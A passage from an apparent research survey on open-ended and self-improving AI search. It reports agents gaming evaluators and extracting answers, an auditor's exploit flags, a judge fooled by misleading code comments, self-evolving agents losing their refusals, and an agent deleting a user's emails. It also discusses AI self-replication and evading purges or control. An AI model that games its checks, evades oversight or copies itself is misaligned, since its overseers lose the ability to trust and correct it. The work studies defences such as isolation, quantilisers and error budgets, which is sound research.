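The study does not report how often the screener was wrong. A false alarm removes a program that might have led to something better, and the unusual programs that an open-ended search most needs may be the most likely to be flagged. A miss can be more serious, because one exploit is enough to take over an island. If a screener caught 26 exploits but missed one in ten, about three would get through.

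A screener that decides which programs can breed becomes part of the evaluator, so the search also selects for exploits that the screener doesn't recognise. Two short runs on one task can't show how quickly programs would evolve to get past the screener.

### Errors of tests and judges

*EvilGenie* compared several ways of detecting exploits on the same submissions. The researchers held back 30 per cent of each problem's tests, to a maximum of ten. They also watched for changes to the test files and had language models read the final programs. People reviewed every submission that any method flagged and a sample of those that none did.

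| Method | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | honest programs that were slow or overlooked an unusual case | three programs that worked only by relying on a pattern in the tests |
| Watching the test files | six agents that deleted a test file after solving the problem correctly | exploits that leave the files unchanged |
| GPT-5 as judge, clear problems | 1 | none found |
| GPT-5 as judge, ambiguous problems | 2 | 2 |

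Hidden tests failed because they came from the same collection as the visible ones, so both sets missed any kind of input that the collection left out. Adding more tests of the same kind would not help. Hidden tests did catch most cases in which an agent wrote the visible answers into its program, so they are an easy first filter.

The judges did better, but the dataset contained only 12 confirmed exploits, too few to rank the best models reliably. A much older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, missed four exploits on the clear problems alone. People did not check most of the submissions that every method had passed, so the true number of misses may be higher. The test would also have been harder if the submissions had come from a search that optimised against the judge.

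The auditing agent in the Meta-Agent Challenge agreed with a human reviewer on all eight deliberately difficult runs. But seven of those runs broke the rules, so only one could have produced a false alarm. The auditor checked each run after it had finished, and its verdicts did not affect what the agents tried next. This protects the auditor from the pressure a screener faces during a search, but it also lets exploits spread until the run ends.

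What a judge reads can matter as much as how capable it is. ACES, another system in the collection by Dharna and colleagues, used MAP-Elites to generate programming puzzles that needed different combinations of ten skills. A language model read each puzzle and labelled the skills it needed, which determined its cell in the archive. When researchers started the archive with only three puzzles, the model writing the puzzles began to add comments listing skills the code did not use. The judging model included those skills in its labels, so most cells filled and the archive looked far more varied than it was.

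The developers solved this by showing the judge only the code. The exploit had corrupted the measure of diversity, not quality, so checking that the solutions worked would not have revealed it. Anyone who screens programs in an evolutionary search should probably remove comments and other explanations too, because the system that writes them is rewarded for a favourable verdict.

### Protecting the evaluator

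An agent that can edit the tests or read the answers can raise its score without doing the task. Making the evaluator read-only stops the agent from changing the tests, and isolating it also keeps the answers out of reach. The Meta-Agent Challenge kept the evaluator and all the answers in a separate container (a closed-off software environment) and gave agents only limited feedback on a development set. Scoring on the final test set required a secret code, which the researchers added only after the agents had stopped working.

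The auditor flagged five runs for attempted exploits, none of which raised the final test score. In one run, an agent built by GPT-5.3-Codex tried to extract answers to the practice problems, but those answers didn't help on the final test. It scored 0.017 in mathematics, while the same model's other two runs scored 0.250 and 0.383. This is the clearest success among the defences tested so far, although five runs are a small sample and the auditor may have missed other exploits.

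Isolating an evaluator protects only what is inside the isolated environment, not its inputs or outputs. In the hallucination experiment, the detector's code was hidden, but it relied on a log that the agents could change. Anthropic's evaluator ran on a remote server, but its scores revealed information about the labels. Making the test files read-only would not have fixed either problem.

An isolated evaluator can still be wrong. GenProg's empty list and the strange prompts in Rainbow Teaming required no tampering, because the evaluators worked as written. A physical experiment is even harder to isolate. Dharna and colleagues recount an attempt to evolve a circuit that would produce a steady, regular signal. The winning circuit instead acted as a radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. It earned a near-perfect score because those signals looked steady during the two milliseconds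 the evaluator measured. The researchers discovered this only when they examined the output with another instrument.

### Tests that change

A search has unlimited time to find the flaws in a fixed test, so one alternative is to keep changing the test. Ofria did a simple version of this by randomising the inputs, which removed the pattern that programs had used to recognise the test, but programs could still pass by chance. Nguyen and colleagues repeatedly retrained their classifier to reject false images, but the search kept finding new ones that fooled it. Changing the test can therefore make each exploit less useful without preventing new ones.

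A test generator that evolves or learns needs its own score, which can also be gamed. PAIRED, a system described by Dharna and colleagues, trains a generator to design tasks that one agent can do and another cannot yet. The generator and the first agent both receive a higher reward when the gap between the two agents' scores grows. This should produce tasks that are possible but still challenging for the second agent.

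In one trial on simulated robots, the generator could change the forces on a robot during an attempt. It appeared to tell the two agents apart, making the task easier for its partner and much harder for the other. The gap between their performances grew, but the second agent did not receive useful training. The researchers did not fully establish how the generator recognised the agents. A sensible precaution would be to make the generator finish designing each task before either agent attempts it, so that it cannot adjust the difficulty to suit one of them.

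Changing tests also make progress harder to measure, because scores may rise from one generation to the next either because the candidates improved or because the tests became easier. Researchers therefore still need a fixed held-out test that neither the candidates nor the test generator can influence. None of these cases compares a fixed test with an evolving one on the same search, so there is less evidence for evolving tests than for private scores or isolated evaluators.

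### Machine-checked proofs

For mathematics and some software, a search can submit a proof that a program called a proof checker verifies line by line. This removes several weaknesses of ordinary tests. A candidate can't pass by a lucky guess, by handling only the inputs that someone thought to test, or by offering a language model's persuasive explanation, because the checker accepts only valid steps.

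The main remaining risk is a valid proof of the wrong statement. Suppose developers ask for a proof that a sorting program's output is always in order. GenProg's program, which always returns an empty list, meets this requirement, and a proof checker would correctly accept the proof. The developers also need to require that the output contains exactly the same items as the input. A proof ensures that the program meets the stated requirement in every case, but people still have to notice what the requirement leaves out.

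This risk grows if the system writes the statement as well as the proof. It could then choose a statement that is easy to prove and sounds like the one people wanted. People can prevent this by setting the statement before the search begins. That is practical for a well-known mathematical problem but much harder for a large program, whose full requirements may be as difficult to write and check as the program itself.

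Proof checkers are software too, and Dharna and colleagues include them among the tools that a search could learn to exploit. They also count mathematical proof among the strongest safeguards, along with independent replication, experiments and expert scrutiny. They don't measure how often a search has exploited a proof checker, so we can't compare that risk with the rates for tests and judges.

Also, proofs can cover only part of what many tasks require. For a GPU kernel, a proof might establish that a faster version always returns the same numbers as the original, but the developers would still have to measure its speed, and the search could exploit the timer.

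## How goals and behaviour drift over generations

An agent can get worse in ways its designers care about without exploiting any flaw in its evaluator. Suppose a search selects agents for how well they repair software, and they really do improve. If no test checks whether they still refuse to write malware, they can become less likely to refuse over generations without any change in their scores.

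### Three levels of incentives

Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish between what the designer wants (the ideal objective), what the search rewards (the explicit incentives), and what the evolved agents themselves pursue (the agent incentives). They illustrate this by imagining that someone ran biological evolution to produce beneficial intelligence.

| Level | In human evolution |
|---|---|
| Ideal objective | beneficial general intelligence |
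| Explicit incentives | survival and reproduction |
| Agent incentives | hunger, sexual desire and other human drives |

Reward hacking comes from a gap between the ideal objective and the explicit incentives. In human evolution, a gap also opened between the explicit incentives and the agent incentives, the drives that people act on. Hunger helped our ancestors survive, but in rich countries more people now die from obesity or drug addiction than from starvation. Birth control lets people satisfy sexual desire without reproducing. These drives worked well in the environment where they evolved, but that environment has changed. An agent that evolved in a test environment could go wrong in the same way once deployed.

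Ecoffet and colleagues also argue that such a gap can be good. Reason evolved because it helped people survive, but people then used it to question their desires and build institutions with other aims. A society that cared only about maximising reproduction would eliminate much of love, justice and creativity as inefficient. Most work on AI safety aims to close the gap, because a powerful system tied to a slightly wrong objective could do enormous damage. In open-ended search, however, the explicit incentives are only a rough guess at what will produce something valuable, so designers may not want agents that follow them faithfully.

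The example is less reassuring for a designer. People approve of how humans have departed from evolution's incentives because they are the ones who departed, and evolution, unlike a designer, has no wishes. An agent that outgrows a crude incentive could move closer to what its designer wants or further from it.

### Why a safety test can expire

Sheth and colleagues express the problem of testing such a system in symbols. Let h(A) be the harm that an artifact A would cause, and let Mₜ be what an observer has learned by time t. The observer's estimate of the risk is

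Rₜ(A) = E[h(A) | Mₜ],

and the artifact is acceptably safe if Rₜ(A) is no higher than some threshold ε. Certification fails if, for some times t < t′ < t*,

Rₜ(Aₜ′) ≤ ε and Rₜ(Aₜ*) > ε.

For example, a search might design cleaning chemicals and reject any product expected to cause more than one injury a year. An early product with an estimate of 0.2 injuries would pass, but this doesn't show that later products will also pass, since one of them could have an estimate of 5.

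This defines a failure but doesn't prove that one will happen. The novelty condition in the definition of open-endedness ensures only that, for an observer who stops learning, some later artifact will be harder to predict, not that it will be more harmful. A search that invents chess puzzles could surprise people forever without hurting anyone. Novelty is dangerous only if some of the surprising artifacts are harmful, which is much more plausible for agents with access to computers than for puzzles. Sheth and colleagues give a corresponding condition for alignment with human values, but acknowledge that it doesn't follow from novelty and learnability alone.

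The formula also requires an estimate of the harm from artifacts that don't exist yet. Both estimates use what the observer knows at time t, so the formula, taken literally, describes an observer who can already tell that the later artifact will be too risky. It doesn't cover the more worrying case of an artifact that looks safe in advance and turns out to be harmful. Even so, a test result applies to the version tested, and how long it stays useful depends on how fast the system changes.

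### Safety before and after self-improvement

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, measured such changes in agents that improve themselves. They studied agents that alter their model's weights, memory, tools or workflow (the sequence of steps an agent follows). The clearest numbers are for memory and workflow. In both cases, the model's weights stayed fixed and the agents were tested on a set of requests for harmful code.

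| What changed | Result | Before | After | After, with a safety reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | harmful code produced | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | harmful code produced | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

In the memory experiment, an agent spent three rounds repairing ordinary software and summarised the strategies that had worked. The researchers then put this summary in its prompt and made the harmful requests. The agent refused less often, but about 25 per cent of its responses neither refused nor succeeded, so the fall in refusals overstates the rise in actual harm. Reminding the agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself recovered only about a quarter of the lost refusals.

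In the workflow experiment, a search spent 20 iterations improving a one-step workflow, scored only on coding performance. The best workflow generated three answers and picked one. This seemingly harmless change made refusals rarer, because one compliant answer is enough for a harmful request to succeed. If each attempt refused independently 36.3 per cent of the time, all three would refuse only 0.363³ ≈ 4.8 per cent of the time, close to the measured refusal rate of 5.6 per cent. Attempts at the same request are unlikely to be fully independent, so this is only a rough check. The selection step also contributed, because it tended to pick detailed solutions. In one case it chose code with working malicious communication over a harmless simulation.

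Changing the weights also reduced safety. Shao and colleagues tested models that had invented coding problems and trained themselves on them. All of the models became less safe, even though the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. When the team tracked two models over 200 training steps, safety declined gradually. Extra safety training raised one evolved model's rate of safe answers from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below its rate before self-training. Another agent, a computer-operating one that had refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites, did neither after training itself.

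Drift through memory can be sudden. In a simulation of 100 rounds of customer service, an agent answered ten test queries after every ten rounds. Its safety stayed roughly steady until round 60, when it collapsed. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds bring high ratings. A safety certification issued at round 50 would no longer have been valid at round 60. This case borders on reward hacking, since the rating was a proxy for good service, but it happened without a population or selection.

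### Which of these results show drift

Shao and colleagues also report high rates of unsafe behaviour with tools, but these results have no baseline from before the agents evolved. In 25 test cases, agents wrote a tool for a harmless task and then reused it where security mattered. Averaged over eight language models, 65.5 per cent of the attempts were unsafe. In another test, researchers hid malicious code in popular software projects and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. The best of six models refused in only 7.28 per cent of cases, but this rose to 69.0 per cent when the prompt told it to check for safety first. This isn't drift, because the agents were careless from the start, but self-improvement can make carelessness permanent when an agent stores an unsafe tool for later use.

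The team also wrote 40 misleading histories by hand, in areas such as sales and medicine, and inserted them into agents' memories. In one case, a medical agent whose past successes involved reassuring patients told someone who had been shot to breathe deeply. The models made unsafe choices in about 72 per cent of cases with these memories and in none without memories. The experiment shows how strongly a model follows a misleading history, but it does not show how often an agent would write one itself.

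*SEABench* (2026), a benchmark for self-evolving agents, raises the broader objection that a difference between agents before and after they evolve doesn't show that a particular change caused a particular failure. Chance or some other factor may be responsible. In the memory experiment, for instance, any long text about coding might have distracted the model from the harmful request. A useful control would add equally long notes that the agent hadn't learned from experience. *SEABench* tries to trace failures to specific changes over long runs.

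*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) isolates the effect of memory in a wider range of settings. It keeps each language model fixed while agents accumulate experience on websites and in simulated households, and compares how often attacks succeed before and after. The household agents learn only from harmless tasks, so harmful examples in their memory could not explain any rise in successful attacks there.

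### Small losses that add up

A change too small to notice in one generation can matter after many. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, calculates that if each generation complies with safety rules 1 per cent less than its parent, compliance falls by about 40 per cent after 50 generations (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605). If an operator investigated any drop of more than 5 per cent, comparing each agent with its parent would never trigger an investigation, but comparing it with the original ancestor would trigger one in the sixth generation.

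The calculation assumes that every generation loses the same share and that nothing restores it. According to the survey, a search that scores only ability will tend to remove safety, rather than let it vary at random, because safety takes effort or limits what an agent can do. This is plausible, but the experiments described above tracked safety over at most 200 training steps or 100 rounds of customer service, and none followed 50 generations of agents.

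### Reported incidents

Accounts from real use are harder to interpret than experiments. Sheth and colleagues relay a report that an OpenClaw agent began deleting its user's emails, although the user had told it to ask before acting. The software had shortened the agent's working memory and dropped that instruction, and the user couldn't stop the agent remotely. The incident shows that an agent can lose a safety instruction during ordinary operation, but this loss was accidental and the agent hadn't evolved.

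The earlier case of an OpenClaw agent that scheduled changes to its own configuration file is closer to the drift in the experiments. Sheth and colleagues add that users can now install "Self-Evolve" extensions that let an agent rewrite its prompts, memory and configuration without asking. They also cite a study that found behaviour drifted over time on Moltbook, a large online community of agents. Such reports show that these changes happen outside the laboratory, but not how often. Without a comparison group, they also can't establish the cause.

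### Breeding and natural selection

A single agent can drift as it rewrites its own memory. In a population, drift also depends on how the agents that reproduce are selected. In breeding, people make that selection. Under natural selection, the variants that persist and copy themselves best become more common without anyone choosing them. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a case of breeding, because people chose the coding tests used to select which agents become parents, while Tierra's programs undergo natural selection.

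*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) calls evolution Darwinian when selection acts on existing variants, Lamarckian when offspring inherit what their parents learned, and agent-directed when agents control where the search effort goes. Evolution in which agents pass on their memories is Lamarckian, even if people choose which agents to copy. In agent-directed evolution, the agents make some of the decisions that a breeder would otherwise make.

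### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that competition will make AI systems selfish whatever most developers intend. He starts with the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later individuals resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI agents meet all three, because developers build many kinds, base new versions on old ones, and copy the successful ones more.

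Hendrycks then argues that natural selection tends to favour selfish behaviour, meaning behaviour that spreads an individual's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the individual intends this. Lions that kill rivals' cubs leave more cubs of their own, so a gene for kindness to all cubs would soon disappear. For AI, he compares an agent told never to break the law with one told not to get caught breaking it. The second can do everything the first can and more, so it will generally perform better, and competitors will copy it. He concludes that the most influential agents are likely to be selfish even if some developers build altruistic ones.

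In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich reply that this argument changes the meaning of "natural selection" halfway through. Dog breeding also meets Lewontin's conditions, and breeders have produced many meek, obedient dogs by stopping aggressive ones from reproducing. The conditions therefore imply that some traits will spread, but not that selfish ones will. Hendrycks's conclusion about selfishness requires blind selection, in which nobody chooses what reproduces. Boudry and Friederich don't claim that bred systems are safe, since an army could breed AI systems to kill, just as people breed fighting dogs.

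Hendrycks anticipated this objection and doesn't think the distinction helps. He argues that people under competitive pressure choose whatever keeps them competitive, so their choices have the same effect as natural selection. The disagreement is therefore about how much freedom developers have. Competition can favour safety if customers and regulators punish unsafe products, but they can only do that when they can see the danger.

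The workflow experiment supports part of each side's case. People chose the score, so this was breeding, but refusals nearly disappeared because the score didn't measure them. Breeders can only select against a trait they measure. However, the agents that stopped refusing became more obedient to whoever gave them instructions, not more selfish. The drift measured so far is evidence that selection and self-modification can weaken safeguards, but it provides little evidence about whether they produce agents that act to preserve themselves.

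### Evolvable AI

In *Evolvable AI* (*PNAS*, April 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry accept that breeding differs from natural selection, but warn that AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution may appear soon and that breeding them could also go wrong. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives their main reasons. Farmers mostly selected for traits that didn't affect their control over the animals, whereas AI developers select for cognitive ability, which may help a system deceive people or escape. A system also doesn't need human-level intelligence to be dangerous, since even the rabies virus manipulates its hosts.

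They also argue that any imperfect attempt to control reproduction selects for the ability to evade it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose one in 1,000 copies of a program can hide from a purge that deletes 99 per cent of the others. After one purge, about 9 per cent of the survivors can hide. If the survivors multiply at equal rates and pass the ability on, a second purge raises the share that can hide to about 91 per cent.

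In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry agrees that systems reproducing in the wild would pose this danger but doubts that current research is close to producing them. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which the *PNAS* paper presents as a step in that direction, still depends on benchmarks set by people. Greater ability also doesn't automatically make a system try to escape. Chess programs now far outplay every human and are no harder to control, though they are weak evidence about agents because a program that only outputs moves has no way to escape. Boudry's comparison with computer viruses is more relevant. Attackers and defenders have adapted to each other for decades without a catastrophe, and parasites rarely wipe out their hosts.

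Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer in *Reply to Boudry* that developers can judge complex systems only by their outward behaviour, so they may miss rare but catastrophic failures. This is a serious limit, because a fault that appears once in 10,000 tasks has about a 90 per cent chance of not appearing in 1,000 tests. Boudry points out in response, in *What Does AI Want?*, that dog breeders also judged animals by their outward traits for thousands of years. However, one badly bred dog could do only limited damage.

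The *PNAS* paper also invokes the precautionary principle, which holds that uncertainty is no reason to delay measures against irreversible harm. Boudry objects that precaution can also cause harm, as when opposition to nuclear power prolonged the use of more harmful fossil fuels. Both nonetheless support keeping self-replicating AI agents out of the wild.

### Which conditions present systems meet

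Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose five properties for judging whether a system could evolve outside human control. They haven't tested how well the properties predict danger, but the list makes systems easier to compare.

| Property | Tierra | Darwin Gödel Machine | OpenClaw agents in the reported incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies itself unaided | yes | no, a fixed program picks the parents | not reported |
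| Changes persist | yes, in offspring | yes, in the archive | yes, in the configuration file |
| Source of variation | copying errors | a language model's edits | the agent's own edits |
| What decides survival | competition for memory and processor time | coding tests that people chose | whether users keep running it |
| Access to outside systems | none | command line | email, scheduled jobs |

No system in the table clearly has all five properties. The OpenClaw agents changed themselves while connected to the outside world, but nobody reported that they left copies behind.

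Some systems can already copy themselves under test conditions. In their reply to Boudry, Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems replicated without an explicit prompt, and others in which language models exploited weaknesses in computers to make unauthorised copies. They note that these abilities didn't come from evolution. For natural selection to take over, the copies would also have to pass on their changes and keep themselves running without people deciding which survive. None of the papers in this dispute documents an AI agent that does all of this outside a closed environment, but Boudry finds it plausible that someone will eventually release one, by accident or on purpose.

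## Limits on selection pressure, novelty and growth

Most of the failures described so far get worse as a search selects harder, runs longer or moves further from anything its designers have tested. Designers can write limits on all three into the search rule. Some of these limits come with proofs that cover less than they seem to, and others are only proposals.

### Stopping early

When OpenAI researchers optimised a language model's answers against a proxy, true quality rose and then fell. Stopping at the peak would have kept the best result. An operator can't observe true quality, but can regularly score the current best candidate on a held-out test. When that score hasn't risen over several checks, the operator stops the search and goes back to the version that scored highest.

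*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) reports the kind of loss that early stopping could prevent. The experiments used two language models, two reading benchmarks and one programming benchmark, and the agents revised their own prompts, memory and workflow for 30 rounds. When the system kept every edit that scored higher on a sample of validation tasks, the agents improved quickly and then lost some of their gains. The largest fall averaged 5.0 points across the six settings and 8.5 points in the worst one. The researchers did not test early stopping.

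Early stopping works best if quality has a single peak, which may not be true in evolutionary search. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent had two ancestors that scored lower than their parents, and a rule that stopped at the first dip would have missed it. Waiting for more checks before stopping reduces this risk but lets the search run further past a real peak.

The held-out test also becomes less reliable with use, because choosing the stopping point is a form of selection. On 200 tasks, chance typically moves a score by about 3.5 points, so the best of ten equally good versions will look about 5.4 points better than it is. Operators therefore need another untouched test for the final result. A rule that ends the whole search is also poorly suited to a search meant to continue, so stopping a single lineage while others continue seems better.

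### Penalising distance from a trusted distribution

Designers can instead let the search run but charge candidates for straying. They start from a trusted distribution, such as the edits a language model proposes before any selection, and choose candidates to maximise

average score − β × divergence,

where the divergence is the Kullback–Leibler measure introduced earlier and β sets the price of moving away. The best solution gives each candidate its original probability multiplied by e^(score/β), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1.

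This limits the average departure but not the departure for any one candidate. Suppose one candidate in 10,000 is harmful and scores 10 because of a flaw in the evaluator, while the others score 0. With β = 1, the harmful candidate's weight grows by a factor of e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000, and its probability rises from 0.01 per cent to about 69 per cent. A larger β would prevent this, but choosing it requires some idea of how large the evaluator's errors can be. Kwa and colleagues proved that such penalties fail when errors are heavy-tailed, which is an extreme case of the same problem.

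Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves a related result for methods that add a reward for imitating people to a reward for scoring well. If such a method always picks one best action from a continuous range, its losses can be unlimited. People who demonstrate the task would almost never choose exactly that action, so their good record is no evidence that it is safe.

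### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantiliser, which limits how much more likely any candidate is to be chosen than it would be under a trusted distribution. It ranks candidates from that distribution by score, keeps the top share q, and picks one of those at random. With q = 0.01 and 1,000 samples, it picks one of the ten best. At q = 1 it samples directly from the trusted distribution, and as q approaches zero it becomes an ordinary maximiser.

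The guarantee follows in two steps. Let D(a) be the probability of candidate a under the trusted distribution. The candidates in the top share have a total probability of q, so the quantiliser divides each of their probabilities by q to make them add up to 1. It gives the rest a probability of zero, and a candidate on the borderline gets part of its share. For every candidate, therefore,

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

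Adding this up over all the harmful candidates gives

chance of harm under the quantiliser ≤ (chance of harm under the trusted distribution)/q.

If one candidate in 10,000 is harmful and q = 0.01, the risk of selecting a harmful one is at most 0.0001/0.01 = 1 per cent. This holds even if every harmful candidate gets a perfect score, and nobody needs to know which candidates are harmful. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) applies the same reasoning to costs, explaining that a 0.1-quantiliser has at most 10 times the expected cost of the trusted distribution, and a 0.01-quantiliser at most 100 times.

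The same bound applies to taking the best of 100 samples, since a harmful candidate can be chosen only if the sample contains one. If scores follow a normal distribution, the 0.01-quantiliser's choice averages 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.51 for the best of 100 and 3.24 for the best of 1,000. When the score is accurate, the gap between 2.67 and 3.24 is the performance given up for the guarantee. The guarantee also depends on how rarely the trusted distribution produces harmful candidates. If one candidate in 50 is harmful, the bound at q = 0.01 is 200 per cent, so it gives no protection.

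### Why the bound fails over generations

Evolution selects repeatedly, and each round starts from the previous round's winners. Suppose a second 0.01-quantiliser uses the first one's output as its trusted distribution. Up to 1 per cent of that output may be harmful, so the bound on the harmful share after the second round is 0.01/0.01 = 1, or 100 per cent, which rules nothing out.

If 100 of a million candidates are harmful and those 100 have the highest scores, the first round keeps the top 10,000, of which 1 per cent are harmful. The second keeps the top 100, all of which are harmful. Gentler selection only delays this. With q = 0.1, the bound reaches 100 per cent after four rounds. With q = 0.5, which discards half the candidates each round, it passes 100 per cent in the fourteenth.

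If every round instead starts from the original distribution, the risks add up rather than multiply. The chance of picking at least one harmful candidate is then at most 2 per cent after two rounds, and this upper bound reaches 100 per cent only after 100 rounds. But the search loses the ability to build on what it has found, which is the reason for using evolution. Quantilisers are therefore much better suited to a single choice, such as which finished program to deploy, than to the breeding loop.

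### Testing quantilisers

Carey also worked out when a quantiliser is the right choice. Suppose the trusted candidates lose an average of 0.5 points to things the score ignores. In the worst case, a 0.1-quantiliser loses 5 points this way and a 0.01-quantiliser loses 50, so a smaller q can lower the guaranteed result even though it raises the score. If the score may overrate candidates but never underrates them, no other strategy has a better worst case than a quantiliser with a suitable q. If the score may underrate them instead, either copying the trusted distribution or maximising the score guarantees a better result.

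Three simulated tasks put this into practice, each with a misleading score:

- A car between two hills had to reach a finish line, but its score rewarded being far to the right. The maximiser stayed on the right-hand hill.
- A hopping robot had to move forward, but its score rewarded leaning forward. The maximiser leaned over and fell.
- A pinball player had to score points without trapping the ball between two bumpers, but the score did not penalise the trick. The maximiser trapped the ball.

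The quantilisers learned by imitating the highest-scoring human attempts at each task, out of a set of 380 to 3,835. They beat the maximiser on true performance in all three tasks, but clearly beat plain imitation of all the attempts only on the hopping robot, and only at q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task where the theory offered a guarantee. This may be partly because a network trained on a few attempts only approximates a true quantiliser. According to a comment on the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought, how to train one is an open problem.

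The experiments are stronger evidence for avoiding full maximisation of a bad score than for using quantilisers in particular. They also involved no breeding. Lehman proposed in 2019 that evolutionary computation could adapt Taylor's idea, along with penalties for changing the environment.

### Error budgets for a whole run

A search can also accumulate edits that do nothing. Suppose a self-modifying agent proposes 1,000 useless edits and tests each at the 5 per cent level, so each has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck. It will accept about 50. If the agent also finds 20 real improvements and accepts them all, about 50 of the 70 or so edits it keeps will be useless.

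An error budget limits the mistakes across a whole run. If the designers want at most a 5 per cent chance of any false acceptance in 1,000 tests, they can test each edit at 0.05/1,000 = 0.00005. If they don't know how many tests there will be, they can test edit number k at the level

αₖ = δ/(k(k + 1)),

where δ is the total budget. Because 1/(k(k + 1)) = 1/k − 1/(k + 1), each term cancels part of the next, and the levels never add up to more than δ. With δ = 0.05, the first edit gets 0.025, the second about 0.0083 and the hundredth about 0.000005.

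*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses such a budget to relax Schmidhuber's demand for a proof before every rewrite. The system may use any method to propose and screen edits. It then freezes one candidate, sets aside part of the budget, and compares the candidate with the current version on fresh data. It installs the candidate only if the result passes at the level set by that part of the budget. Failed attempts also use up budget. The candidate must not be able to alter the evaluator or the budget records.

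If each test is valid, the chance of a false acceptance on attempt k is at most αₖ. The chance of at least one false acceptance in the whole run is at most the sum of these levels, which is at most δ. This guarantee is weaker than the original Gödel machine's, because it shows only that the new version scores better than the old one, not that changing now is better than waiting for a better change. It also does not cover flaws in the score, since a reliable exploit easily passes a statistical test.

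### What the budgets cost

Strict levels require more evidence. For one simple test, Wu and colleagues show that the following number of comparisons is enough to accept an improvement of size μ with probability at least 1 − β:

n > (2/μ²) · (√log(1/α) + √log(1/β))².

Under this formula, a 90 per cent chance of accepting a gain of 5 percentage points requires about 9,500 comparisons for the first edit and about 20,100 for the hundredth. The shrinking levels therefore only roughly double the number of comparisons over a hundred edits, whereas halving the gain quadruples it.

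In one experiment, the system tuned a numerical integration program over 40 rounds in each of 2,000 runs. A quick check on eight tasks let through at least one bad edit in 76.5 per cent of runs. The error budget let through none and raised the share of tasks the final program solved from 75.8 to 77.7 per cent, but it took about nine times as many comparisons. Testing each edit separately at the 5 per cent level also let no bad edits through, with slightly fewer comparisons than the error budget. With a stricter definition of a solved task, even the quick check made no mistakes.

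In simulations with artificial edits, the whole-run budget reduced the share of runs with a false acceptance from between 3 and 4 per cent with separate tests to at most 0.2 per cent. However, nearly all the false acceptances it prevented were of edits that had no effect, not harmful ones, and it also missed some real improvements.

Wu and colleagues also tested their system on two steps of a real learning process. It accepted a new version of an image classifier that improved accuracy by about 12 points. It rejected the next version, which had gained 0.4 points during development but nothing on 25,000 fresh comparisons. The run shows that the procedure works mechanically, but two decisions are too few to establish an error rate.

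They also prove that if the levels add up to a fixed budget and each test can supply only a limited strength of evidence, the expected number of acceptances over an endless run is finite. Such a system will almost certainly stop changing eventually. Larger tests can avoid this, but then the amount of testing has to keep growing.

### Limiting the share of mistakes

Gao, Qi and Cui therefore limit the expected share of accepted edits that are bad, instead of the chance of even one mistake. One bad edit is 20 per cent of five accepted edits but 2 per cent of 50, so a system that has accepted many edits can be less strict. Their method, TRUST, starts with a budget of 0.30 for 30 rounds. At the default rate of spending, it tests the first edit at the 0.01 level and, after four acceptances, can test at the 0.05 level. A language model can shift spending towards promising edits, and the guarantee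 holds even if its predictions are wrong.

The agents had only 200 validation tasks. By the formula above, even a 20-point gain would need about 590 comparisons, so strict budgets for the whole run unsurprisingly failed here. One of the two versions tested accepted nothing, and the other accepted three edits across all its runs. The table averages the six settings for the methods that made progress. A third comparison method, PACE, limits mistakes within each round but not across rounds.

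| Rule for accepting edits | Final gain | Accepted edits that did not help | Largest fall in performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any higher score | 23.6 points | 45.6% | 5.0 points |
| PACE | 22.4 points | 1.1% | 0.01 points |
| TRUST | 24.8 points | 2.8% | 0.05 points |

TRUST's main benefit was steadier progress. It avoided almost all the setbacks, but its average final gain was only about 1.2 points higher than that of the rule that accepted any higher score, and it did worse than that rule in two of the six settings. TRUST also accepted only 11 to 21 per cent of the edits that would have helped, compared with 38 to 60 per cent for the other rule.

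The formal guarantee is much weaker than these results. It counts only an edit that loses at least 10 points as bad, and allows an average of 30 per cent of accepted edits to be that bad. A series of smaller losses would not violate the guarantee. It also assumes a limit on how much reusing the same validation tasks inflates later scores, and the researchers have no way to work out that limit from the data.

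### Bloat and parsimony pressure

Evolving programs also tend to grow. In genetic programming, which evolves computer programs by changing them at random and swapping pieces between parents, long runs often produce much longer programs that score hardly any better. Researchers call this bloat. One common explanation is that idle code, which has no effect on the program's output, protects working code. In a program with ten working lines and 90 idle ones, a random change to one line misses the working lines nine times out of ten, whereas without the idle lines it would always hit a working one. The offspring of padded programs are therefore more likely to keep their parents' scores.

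Parsimony pressure counteracts this by subtracting a penalty for length:

adjusted score = score − c × length.

The Price equation shows how large c has to be. If programs reproduce in proportion to their adjusted scores, selection leaves the average length unchanged when the covariance between adjusted score and length is zero. That covariance equals Cov(score, length) − c × Var(length), so

c = Cov(score, length)/Var(length).

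Suppose three programs have lengths of 10, 20 and 30 lines and scores of 2, 5 and 4. Breeding in proportion to score would raise the average length from 20 lines to 21.8. The formula gives c = 0.1, and subtracting 0.1 per line from each program's score leaves adjusted scores of 1, 3 and 1, which keep the average length at 20.

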